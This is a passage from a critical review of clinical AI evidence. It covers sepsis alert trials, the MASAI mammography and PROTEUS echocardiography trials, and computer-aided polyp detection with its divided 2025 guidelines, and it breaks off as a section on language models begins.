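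### Whether patients do better

None of these validation studies shows whether version 2 helps patients. Such evidence is often missing for sepsis models. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts and found that only three examined the effects of using the alerts, not just their accuracy.

The main evidence on deaths for Epic's model is a study by Cull and colleagues, who compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts based on version 1. The odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. Dutta and colleagues warn that this result is prone to bias, because alerts can lead staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis patients die. If alerts add 25 patients with mild sepsis, one of whom dies, the death rate drops from 20% to 17% even though the alerts saved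 nobody.

Randomized trials of AI alerts have mostly shown faster treatment. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomized 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth to ordinary care or to care with a warning flag and a message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and median days alive and out of hospital within 28 days rose from 22.5 to 24.1. Hospital Pharmacy Europe noted that the difference in hospital deaths was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real difference. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist.

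Taj and colleagues' review includes a cluster-randomized trial at a Thai hospital that compared 256 sepsis patients treated with a machine-learning alert with 318 treated without one. The share who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. Staff there were already giving antibiotics quickly, which left little for the alert to improve.

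The studies of AI alerts that report fewer deaths are larger but not randomized. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded to an alert within three hours than when they did not, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. But clinicians may respond faster to patients whose sepsis is easier to recognize and treat, so the alert may not explain the whole difference. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes a study by Boussina and colleagues of a system that alerted emergency nurses. Mortality among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after the system was introduced. This study, like the one by Cull and colleagues, compared two periods, so other changes in care could have contributed.

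SCREEN, the largest randomized trial of sepsis alerts described here, tested a simple rule without machine learning. It covered 60,055 patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia from 2019 to 2021, according to a summary by Critical Care Reviews. The software raised an alert when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Wards switched from silent to visible alerts in random order. The trial counted deaths among all patients on the wards, so extra diagnoses of mild sepsis could not lower the death rate.

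In the raw data, 3.2% of patients died with visible alerts and 3.1% without them. After adjustment for differences between wards and over time, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts (confidence interval 7% to 23%). The adjustment was planned and well justified, because the wards used the alerts more in the later months, when more patients had COVID-19. But the benefit appears only after the adjustment, so the result depends on how well the statistical model accounted for the pandemic. Patients on wards with visible alerts also had more dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use.

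Simple rules are cheaper to build and easier to check than AI, so it matters whether AI alerts save more lives. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* pooled 36 studies published by December 2021 and estimated that machine-learning alerts cut the risk of death by 44% and rule-based alerts by 27%. The confidence intervals overlap widely, at 20% to 61% for machine learning and 15% to 37% for rules. Only six of the studies were randomized, and researchers tested the two kinds of alert in different hospitals and on different patients, which could explain the difference.

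A health system that plans to replace version 1, or a simple rule, with version 2 could still test the change directly by switching its hospitals in random order and counting deaths among all their patients, as SCREEN did.

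## Two imaging trials with opposite results: mammography and stress echocardiography

Two AI systems, one for reading breast X-rays and one for reading heart ultrasound scans, did well on past cases and were then tested in large randomized trials. Both were non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a fixed margin. The Swedish mammography trial, MASAI, showed non-inferiority, but the British heart trial, PROTEUS, did not, although its best estimate slightly favoured the AI.

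### How MASAI used the AI score

Under European guidelines, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But the second reading doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

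The software, Transpara version 1.7, scores each mammogram from 1 to 10, and about a tenth of mammograms get each score. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots, and the radiologists looked at the mammogram without the marks before viewing them. They had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

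The first results, from 80,033 women, came out in 2023. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the comparison group, a reduction of 44.3%. Most of that reduction follows from the design, because reading nine-tenths of mammograms once and one-tenth twice takes 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which is 45% fewer. The 44.3% also refers to the number of readings, not the time radiologists spent on them.

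With AI, radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in the full trial population, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29% (confidence interval 9% to 51%).

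### Interval cancers and the "12% reduction"

Finding more cancers is not enough to show that screening has improved, so MASAI's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Considerations for Evaluating the Introduction of New Cancer Screening Technology* (2022) explains that most interval cancers cause symptoms and that they tend to be aggressive, so earlier detection would probably help. If a new technology finds more cancers but the rate of interval cancers stays level, the extra ones may be slow-growing tumours that the next screening would have caught in time, or tumours that would never have caused harm. Finding harmless tumours, called overdiagnosis, leads to needless treatment.

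The interval cancer results followed in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, analysed nearly all of the 105,934 women in the trial. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group, a ratio of 0.88. Lund University announced this in *AI support in breast cancer screening* as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93.

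The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The whole interval had to lie below 1.20 to show non-inferiority, because the margin was 20%, and below 1 to show superiority. MASAI therefore showed that AI-supported reading was non-inferior, but not that it reduces interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

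The result was also close to the margin. By a rough calculation from the counts, two or three more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval past 1.20. But even a ratio of 1.18, the actual upper end, would mean only about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women, which a health service might accept in exchange for 44% less reading.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant gain, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in sensitivity is weaker evidence than it looks, because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. It therefore rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even harmless ones. If the AI group had had the same interval cancer rate as the comparison group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

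Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Even if that fall is real, it accounts for about one in seven of the extra cancers. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. But overdiagnosed tumours can also be small and slow to spread. A second round of screening would be a better test, because if AI had found dangerous cancers early, fewer should turn up in the AI group next time.

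The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. For example, 43 were invasive cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59 in the other group. Gommers and colleagues report these comparisons only descriptively, and a rough confidence interval for the subtype difference, the largest in relative terms, includes the possibility of no difference.

Retrospective studies of the same software version had suggested more room for improvement, since 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening. In the trial, the best estimate of the reduction in interval cancers was 12%. A radiologist can't conclude from a score of 10 that a woman has cancer, because only about six in every 100 women with that score have a cancer that screening detects. Under ordinary double reading, two radiologists had also already looked at the mammograms that preceded the interval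 cancers and seen nothing that warranted a recall.

Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". MASAI did not measure mortality, and how far to trust surrogates is disputed in other kinds of screening too.

### PROTEUS and its missed endpoint

In stress echocardiography, a clinician compares ultrasound images of the heart at rest and under stress from exercise or a drug. If part of the heart wall moves poorly under stress, a coronary artery may be narrowed. Some patients then have invasive angiography, in which doctors thread a tube into the arteries and inject dye to see any narrowing directly. Reading the ultrasound takes skill, and *PROTEUS Study*, the trial's protocol by Woodward, Bajre and colleagues, puts its accuracy at 60% to 94%.

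EchoGo Pro, made by the Oxford company Ultromics, measures how the heart wall moves and reports whether severe coronary artery disease is likely. *Automated echocardiographic detection of severe coronary artery disease using artificial intelligence* (O'Driscoll, Upton and colleagues, 2021) reported a sensitivity of 84.4% and a specificity of 92.7% in internal validation, and similar accuracy on an independent American dataset. That dataset had only 154 scans, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Echocardiography*.

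Cardiovascular Business' *AI improves detection of severe CAD in stress echocardiograms* describes how four specialists also read past scans from one American centre twice, a month apart, once with the AI's result and once without it. With the AI, sensitivity rose by 10% and the AUROC reached 0.93, but the specialists were not deciding how to manage actual patients.

PROTEUS tested the software in 20 British hospitals, enrolling 2,341 patients and following 2,213 of them for six months. Clinicians in both groups decided whom to refer for angiography, but those in the AI group also got a report giving a high or low probability of severe disease. The main measure was the AUROC for making a correct referral. A referral was correct if the angiogram showed disease that warranted a procedure to restore blood flow, and a decision not to refer was wrong if the patient had a heart attack or cardiac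 death within six months. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *PROTEUS* (2021), the team replaced a broader measure with this one in May 2022, about six months into recruitment.

The AUROC was 0.63 with AI and 0.55 without it, a difference of 0.09 when calculated from unrounded values, according to Medicom's (2024) report from the conference where the team presented the trial. The lower end of the confidence interval was −0.22, but the margin of 0.05 required it to be above −0.05.

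| Result | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | Non-inferior if the interval is | Superior if the interval is | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, ratio of interval cancer rates | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) | below 1.20 | below 1 | Non-inferior, not superior |
| PROTEUS, difference in AUROC | 0.09 (−0.22 to 0.39) | above −0.05 | above 0 | Neither |
| PROTEUS, low-volume centres only | 0.25 (−0.02 to 0.62) | above −0.05 | above 0 | Within the margin, not superior |

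PROTEUS did not show that the AI made referrals worse. Its confidence interval is so wide that the AI could have made them much worse or much better. The result also depends on few cases. The European Society of Cardiology's *PROTEUS Trial suggests AI for heart scans may benefit decision making* (2024) reports that 34 of 49 referrals were correct with AI and 27 of 36 without it. Among patients who were not referred, 19 had a heart attack or cardiac death with AI and 22 without it.

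The counts do not show clinicians referring patients almost at random, as an AUROC of 0.55 would normally suggest. For a yes-or-no decision, the AUROC is ordinarily the average of sensitivity and specificity, which here would be about 0.77 without AI and 0.81 with it. The published figures probably come from a different calculation.

In *PROTEUS*, Ross Upton, the founder of Ultromics and the trial's lead author, blames the missed endpoint mainly on a low referral rate. He says the team expected to refer about 15% of patients and referred about 8%. The published count is lower, at 85 of 2,213 patients, or just under 4%.

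Optimistic assumptions from the earlier studies also made the trial too small. The protocol assumed an AUROC of 0.95 in both groups, based on previous results with the software, and disease in one in 13 patients. Only about one in 22 counted as having disease. AUROC estimates also vary more by chance when the true value is near the middle of the scale than when it is near the top, so a trial sized for 0.95 will give a wide interval if the true figure is much lower. The protocol allowed the trial's size to be changed after a check of the disease rate at 750 patients, but recruitment still ended short of the planned 2,500.

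### The finding in low-volume centres

In hospitals that did fewer stress echocardiograms, the AUROC was 0.58 with AI and 0.33 without it. The European Society of Cardiology said in a press release that AI had improved decisions by less experienced clinicians. This is plausible, because the weakest readers also improved most in the earlier reader study. But the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, and an AUROC of 0.33, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, more likely reflects a small number of cases than clinicians who reliably refer the wrong patients.

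The protocol also listed nine subgroup analyses, including sex, age and make of ultrasound machine. If the AI made no difference to anyone, nine independent comparisons would still have a 37% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Upton describes the subgroup results as "hypothesis-generating". Upton and Paul Leeson, a senior colleague on the trial, founded Ultromics and own shares in it, and the company sponsored the trial. This is another reason to want a separate trial in low-volume centres.

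### Why the trials came out differently

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound*, a review, treats PROTEUS as a case where strong retrospective performance did not carry over into care, and concludes that implementation matters more than accuracy alone. That conclusion may be right, but PROTEUS's results were too imprecise to establish it. The AI also had quite different jobs in the two trials.

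In MASAI, the AI sorted mammograms before a radiologist opened them, and its score could remove the second reading without anyone's agreement. In PROTEUS, clinicians could use the AI's report at their discretion, and it often gave them little to act on. Mahdavi, White and colleagues, in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, analysed 854 patients in the AI group. The software rejected 26% of the scans for poor image quality. Its result matched the clinician's on 60% and differed on 13%.

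Clinicians saw signs of disease in 153 patients. The software rated only 38 of them as high-risk, rated 77 as low-risk, and rejected the scans of the other 38. It flagged only 36 patients whose scans the clinician considered normal, about 4% of the total, so it had few chances to prevent a missed diagnosis. Mahdavi and colleagues also surveyed 61 British cardiologists about AI tools in general. When an AI disagreed with them, the cardiologists tended to trust their own judgement and look for more evidence, such as another test or a colleague's opinion.

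The comparison group also matters. In MASAI, the AI had to make up for the absence of a second radiologist, who finds a modest number of additional cancers but takes a lot of time, so matching the old method was worthwhile. In PROTEUS, the AI was added to the same clinician's work and saved no steps. If PROTEUS had met its margin, it would have shown hospitals that adding the software was acceptably safe, but they would still have needed some benefit to justify paying for it.

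MASAI also had a more dependable endpoint. In PROTEUS, only referred patients had the angiogram that could confirm disease. If a patient had a badly narrowed artery, the decision not to refer them still counted as correct unless they had a heart attack or died of cardiac causes within six months. Statisticians call the error from checking the two groups against different standards differential verification bias. Suppose each trial arm has 100 patients with severe narrowing, and clinicians refer 40 of them without AI and 50 with it. If one in ten of the unreferred patients has a heart attack, measured sensitivity is 40 out of 46 (87%) without AI and 50 out of 55 (91%) with it. True sensitivity is 40% without AI and 50% with it, so the trial would measure a gain of four percentage points instead of ten.

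MASAI's sensitivity figures have a milder version of this problem, because only recalled women had further tests and some slow cancers will not appear until a later screening. Its main endpoint, the interval cancer rate, largely avoids the problem because it covers all women in each group, recalled or not, and interval cancers are usually found through symptoms.

MASAI had more uniform conditions too. One unit in Malmö read all the mammograms, which all came from a single make of machine. PROTEUS used scans from 20 hospitals, each following its own local practice. MASAI's uniformity made a clear result easier to get but leaves more doubt about whether that result would hold elsewhere.

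### Decisions the trials can support

MASAI supports using Transpara 1.7 to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram in a screening programme like Sweden's that has experienced radiologists. In the trial, only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone. Lund University says many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening.

The evidence is weaker for other products. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found an AUROC of 0.928 for a newer version of MASAI's software on Norwegian data, and cites 0.928 and 0.921 for two other commercial models. Products with similar AUROCs may still send different women to a second reader or mark different spots. The newer version of MASAI's software gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% for the older version, but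 to no more of the interval cancers. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* reports that the company's system detected 25% of previously missed interval cancers when it reviewed the mammograms of 125,000 women. MASAI's results suggest that fewer than 25% would be diagnosed earlier in practice.

Countries that use a single reader face a different decision. American radiologists interviewed in Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026) pointed out that one person normally reads each mammogram in the United States. AI therefore cannot save a second reading there, and MASAI did not compare one radiologist using AI with one working alone. AI's accuracy may also vary by location. The meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled results for AI reading alone and found an AUROC of about 0.89, but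 estimated that the figure in a new programme could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

MASAI also does not support dropping the human reader, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. In the retrospective studies, 10% to 13% of screen-detected cancers scored below 10. At MASAI's detection rate, about 0.6 to 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women could be missed if nobody read those mammograms, more than the 0.44 per 1,000 that a second reader typically adds. A programme could leave unread only the mammograms with the very lowest scores, but that would need its own trial.

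PROTEUS does not show that EchoGo Pro is as good as ordinary practice, or that it is harmful. The software already had regulatory clearance, and the protocol called for whichever cleared version was in ordinary use, so the result may not describe a single fixed product. Another trial would be most justified in low-volume centres. Giving a coronary CT scan, which is less invasive than angiography, to a random sample of unreferred patients would show how many cases of severe disease clinicians miss with and without the AI.

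## Polyp detection in colonoscopy: many trials and divided guidelines

More than 40 randomized trials have tested AI that helps doctors find polyps, small growths in the bowel, but none measured whether it prevents cancer. In 2025, three guideline panels reviewed largely the same trials. One recommended the software, one recommended against using it routinely, and one made no recommendation.

### What the software does and how trials score it

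In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the tube out. Most bowel cancers develop from polyps, so finding and removing them can prevent cancer. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it.

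The polyps that matter most are adenomas and sessile serrated lesions. Both can turn into cancer, and sessile serrated lesions are harder to see. Trials usually report the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Differentiation of Colon Polyps*, a 2019 review, reports that ADR ranges from 7% to 53% between endoscopists. Patients whose endoscopists have a higher ADR are less likely to later develop bowel cancer or die of it.

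The ADR is a surrogate outcome, and researchers use it because cancers are too rare and slow to count in an ordinary trial. The computer model behind the 2025 guidelines predicts that 82 of every 10,000 people will develop bowel cancer within ten years of an ordinary colonoscopy, and 71 after one with CADe. The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two such risks, p₁ and p₂, is roughly:

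n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With risks of 0.0082 and 0.0071, that comes to about 98,000 people per group, followed for ten years.

### Trials and everyday practice

A 2024 meta-analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 randomized trials with over 36,000 cases, according to Inside Precision Medicine. The adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with computer-aided detection (CADe) and 36.7% without it, a ratio of 1.21 (confidence interval 1.15 to 1.28). In some of the trials, patients had a second colonoscopy right after the first to show what the first had missed. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports that endoscopists missed 16.1% of adenomas with CADe and 35.3% without it.

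Results from ordinary practice are less convincing. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Falls Short in Real-World Practice* reports that Harsh Patel's team at the University of Kansas pooled eight non-randomized studies of 9,782 patients. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 44% with computer-aided detection (CADe) and 38% without it, but the pooled ratio of 1.11 was not statistically significant.

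The two results are closer than that headline suggests. The difference between colonoscopy with and without CADe was eight percentage points in the trials and six in ordinary practice. The confidence interval for the ratio in ordinary practice, 0.97 to 1.28, includes both 1 (no effect) and the trials' 1.21, so the data neither prove nor rule out a gain there. The inconsistency between studies is more worrying, because a third of the real-world studies favoured colonoscopy without CADe, while none of the trials in an earlier meta-analysis did.

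Endoscopists in the trials knew when the software was on and that researchers were watching. If being watched made them more careful with every patient, the software would have had less to add, and the trials would have understated its effect. The trials would have overstated it only if endoscopists tried harder with the software on or relaxed with it off. There is no obvious sign that they relaxed, since the comparison groups' ADRs were similar, at 36.7% in the trials and 38% in ordinary practice, although the patients differed.

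Outside trials, endoscopists can also switch the software off or ignore it. Patel's team raised this possibility because they also found no significant increase in harmless polyps or inspection time, as we would expect if endoscopists seldom used the software. But in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024) found almost no gain even when patients were randomly assigned to CADe. Among 497 patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, the ADR was 38.4% with CADe and 37.7% without it. This trial was small, and a rough confidence interval for the difference runs from −8 to +9 percentage points, so the result is compatible with the gain in the pooled trials. A larger pragmatic trial by Zimmermann-Fraedrich and colleagues also reported no effect on adenoma detection.

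The weaker design of the real-world studies could hide a gain from CADe or create an apparent one, because the patients examined with and without it may differ. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without CADe, then with it, then without it again. In the first two phases, endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients who came for a check after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those who came because of symptoms. At those rates, if one group in a study had ten percentage points more follow-up patients and ten fewer patients with symptoms than the other, its detection rate would be almost three points higher with no help from AI.

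The endoscopists' skill may also matter. In the Norwegian study, inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of colonoscopies before CADe and 39.5% with it. The share for experienced endoscopists did not change significantly (28.3% before and 26.7% with CADe). *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 1,356 people in Taiwan, in settings where detection rates were already high. CADe was non-inferior, but it significantly raised detection only in an exploratory subgroup of people with a positive stool test for hidden blood.

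Skill is still not an established explanation. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, reviewed 43 studies of CADe and found no consistent pattern by endoscopists' experience. Subgroup results also conflict. The 44-trial meta-analysis found a smaller benefit in people with a positive stool test, while Hsu and colleagues found a significant benefit only in that group. Differences between products seem too small to explain much. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a 2026 analysis of 48 randomized trials, estimated that the three products with the best evidence raise the ADR by 15% to 26%.

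A hospital with skilled endoscopists should therefore expect a smaller gain than the eight points found in the trials, and perhaps none. A training hospital has better reason to expect a gain.

### Whether finding more adenomas prevents cancer

Most of the additional adenomas found with computer-assisted detection (CADe) are small. Endoscopists using CADe find 0.22 more adenomas per colonoscopy but only 0.01 more advanced ones, the kind most likely to become cancer, according to the European guideline, *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2026) states that doctors must remove more than 2,000 polyps of 5 mm or less to prevent one case of cancer.

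Small polyps do not explain why trials and ordinary practice differ, since the ADR includes adenomas of every size in both, but they do raise doubts about the ADR as a surrogate. Clinical experts advising NICE, which issues guidance on treatments and devices for England's health service, explain in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) that the studies linking higher ADRs to fewer cancers date from before AI. Endoscopists at that time probably raised their rates through better technique, which exposes more of the bowel lining, whereas CADe can only mark what is already on the screen.

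Suppose one endoscopist reaches an ADR of 45% by looking carefully behind every fold, and another goes from 37% to 45% because software points out tiny polyps in plain view. Their scores are the same, but the first probably prevents more cancers, because a large or flat lesion behind a fold never appears in the second endoscopist's video. The ADR also doesn't count a second adenoma in the same patient, so an endoscopist can score well and still leave polyps behind.

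Downes and colleagues make the reasonable counterargument that small adenomas can grow into advanced ones, so removing them early has some value. In the 44 trials, endoscopists also found advanced lesions in slightly more patients with AI (12.7%) than without it (11.5%), and the confidence interval for the ratio (1.02 to 1.32) just excludes no effect. When NICE's reviewers analysed each product separately, none significantly increased the detection of advanced adenomas, but these analyses included fewer patients and so were more likely to miss a real effect. Shahnaz Sultan, who led the American guideline, was sceptical in Patient Care Online (2025): "Right now, AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions."

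More trials of the same kind would not settle this, because they would measure the ADR more precisely without testing its link to cancer. The guideline panels therefore relied on a simulation from *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (Hassan, Repici and colleagues, 2025), which modelled groups of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69 over ten years. In the simulation, 0.82% of people developed bowel cancer after colonoscopy screening without CADe, and 0.71% did after screening with it. The confidence interval for the difference ranged from a reduction of 0.43 percentage points with CADe to an increase of 0.21.

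The simulation cannot validate the surrogate, because it assumes the surrogate works. Hassan and colleagues took the rise in ADR from the trials and used the association from an observational study to estimate its effect on cancers. If polyps found by AI are less dangerous than those found through better technique, the true benefit is smaller than the simulation estimates.

### More follow-up colonoscopies

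People who have had adenomas removed often return for further colonoscopies, known as surveillance. In the simulation, CADe raised the share of people needing surveillance over ten years from 26.5% to 32.8% (the confidence interval for the increase was 5.8 to 6.9 percentage points). The guidelines put this at 635 more people per 10,000, compared with 11 fewer cancers and two fewer deaths, or about 58 more people in surveillance for each cancer prevented. Some of them will experience only the inconvenience and anxiety of repeated procedures, because their polyps would never have become cancer.

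The trade-off depends on how a country screens. Where people have a colonoscopy only after a positive stool test, more than half need surveillance even without CADe, and CADe raised the share by 0.8 percentage points. The estimated reduction in cancers was also smaller, at five per 10,000, and was again compatible with no effect. On these estimates, about 16 more people would need surveillance for each cancer prevented. The simulation showed no significant increase in complications such as bleeding under either kind of screening.

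### Whether endoscopists lose skill

Endoscopists who get used to the software may become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without CADe in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021. Sánchez reports that the ADR of 19 experienced endoscopists fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after statistical adjustment.

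According to The Hospitalist, after introducing the software the centres assigned colonoscopies at random to be done with or without AI. This makes it unlikely that endoscopists kept AI for difficult patients and examined the easy ones without it. The comparison between the two periods was not randomized, though, and Sánchez notes that the season, the mix of patients or a longer-term trend could have contributed to the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* against concluding that AI alone caused it.

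Pedersen and colleagues found no significant drop in polyp detection in Norway after endoscopists stopped using CADe. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they started using the software and in 27.2% after they stopped. The odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 in Poland. A drop as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a modest one remains possible. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would not have shown a decline in detection of the smallest adenomas.

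Both findings could be correct. The Polish endoscopists were still using CADe with other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once endoscopists stop using the software. They also cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when CADe was on, a habit that could carry over to colonoscopies without it.

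A loss of skill would matter most when the software fails or in hospitals that have it in only some rooms. The loss could also distort trials in which the same endoscopists work with and without AI. Suppose endoscopists have an ADR of 28% before they ever use CADe, and afterwards reach 30% with it but only 22% without it. A trial at that point would show a gain of eight percentage points, although introducing the software had raised the ADR by only two. The pooled trials show no clear sign of this, since the ADRs in their comparison groups were about the same as in ordinary practice.

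### How the panels reached different recommendations

All three panels used GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Panels lower the rating if the trials are prone to bias, too small or inconsistent, if failed trials may have gone unpublished, or if the evidence is indirect (from different patients, treatments or outcomes than the ones in question). A large set of trials can therefore provide moderate certainty about missed adenomas but very low certainty about cancer, as in the European guideline.

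GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. A recommendation is strong if nearly all informed patients would want the same thing, and weak if the choice depends on what a patient values.

The panel for BMJ Rapid Recommendations, a guideline series of the medical journal The BMJ, wrote *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025). The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) panel wrote *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan and colleagues, 2025), and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) panel wrote the statement by Bretthauer and colleagues.

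| Panel | Recommendation | Certainty about cancers and deaths | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ | Weak, against routine use | Benefit on cancers highly uncertain; low certainty of little or no effect on deaths | Many patients would bear the burdens, while the benefits are small and uncertain |
| AGA | None for or against | Very low | Benefits and harms are closely balanced; cost and resources also count |
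| ESGE | Weak, in favour, for screening and surveillance only | Very low for cancers, low for deaths | A possible reduction in cancer outweighs the burden of follow-up |

The ratings are too similar to explain the disagreement. Lack of access to each other's evidence doesn't explain why the Americans and the BMJ group differed either, because Sultan was also on the BMJ panel. The ESGE vote makes the source of the disagreement clearer. Members chose between two prepared statements, both of which described the benefits as uncertain. The first gave more weight to avoiding follow-up, anxiety and overdiagnosis, and the second to possibly avoiding cancer. The second won by 13 votes to six, so the recommendation would have been reversed if four of its supporters had switched.

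By the simulation's estimates, CADe lowers a screened person's chance of bowel cancer over ten years by 0.11 percentage points and raises their chance of needing surveillance by 6.4 points. Reasonable people could choose either way. According to the ESGE statement, the BMJ panel found no relevant studies of what patients want from CADe, so both panels had to infer it. Larry Kim, the AGA's president-elect, said in The Hospitalist (2025) that "when evidence for benefit is uncertain, underlying values are critical." Each panel's membership may have influenced what it inferred. The BMJ panel had three patient partners, 11 healthcare providers and seven methodologists, while the ESGE recruited its panel from members with expertise in colonoscopy.

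In March 2026 NICE took another approach, allowing England's health service to use six CADe products for four years on condition that the companies collect the missing evidence. This includes detection rates by polyp size and type, cancers diagnosed after colonoscopy, and changes in how doctors manage patients. NICE can withdraw permission if the work stalls. Its reviewers put the chance that each product is cost-effective at about 50%, so the health service risks paying for something that doesn't help.

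ACCEPT, the study in which the Polish centres took part, may test the surrogate directly. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, expects it to help determine whether better detection reduces cancer and deaths. If the Polish loss of skill is real, ACCEPT's comparison patients may be getting worse colonoscopies than they would have had before the software arrived, and researchers will have to allow for that when interpreting any difference in cancer rates.

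## Language models advising clinicians and patients

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can comment on almost any patient, while each program in the sepsis, mammography and colonoscopy trials did one job. Clinicians use language models to check their decisions, and patients ask them what is wrong and whether to see a doctor. Researchers have run a large randomized study of each use. In both, the models were mostly right about the medical problem, but Kenyan patients whose clinicians used a model did not measurably do better, and British volunteers who consulted one did not make better decisions.

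### One tool and two studies in Kenya

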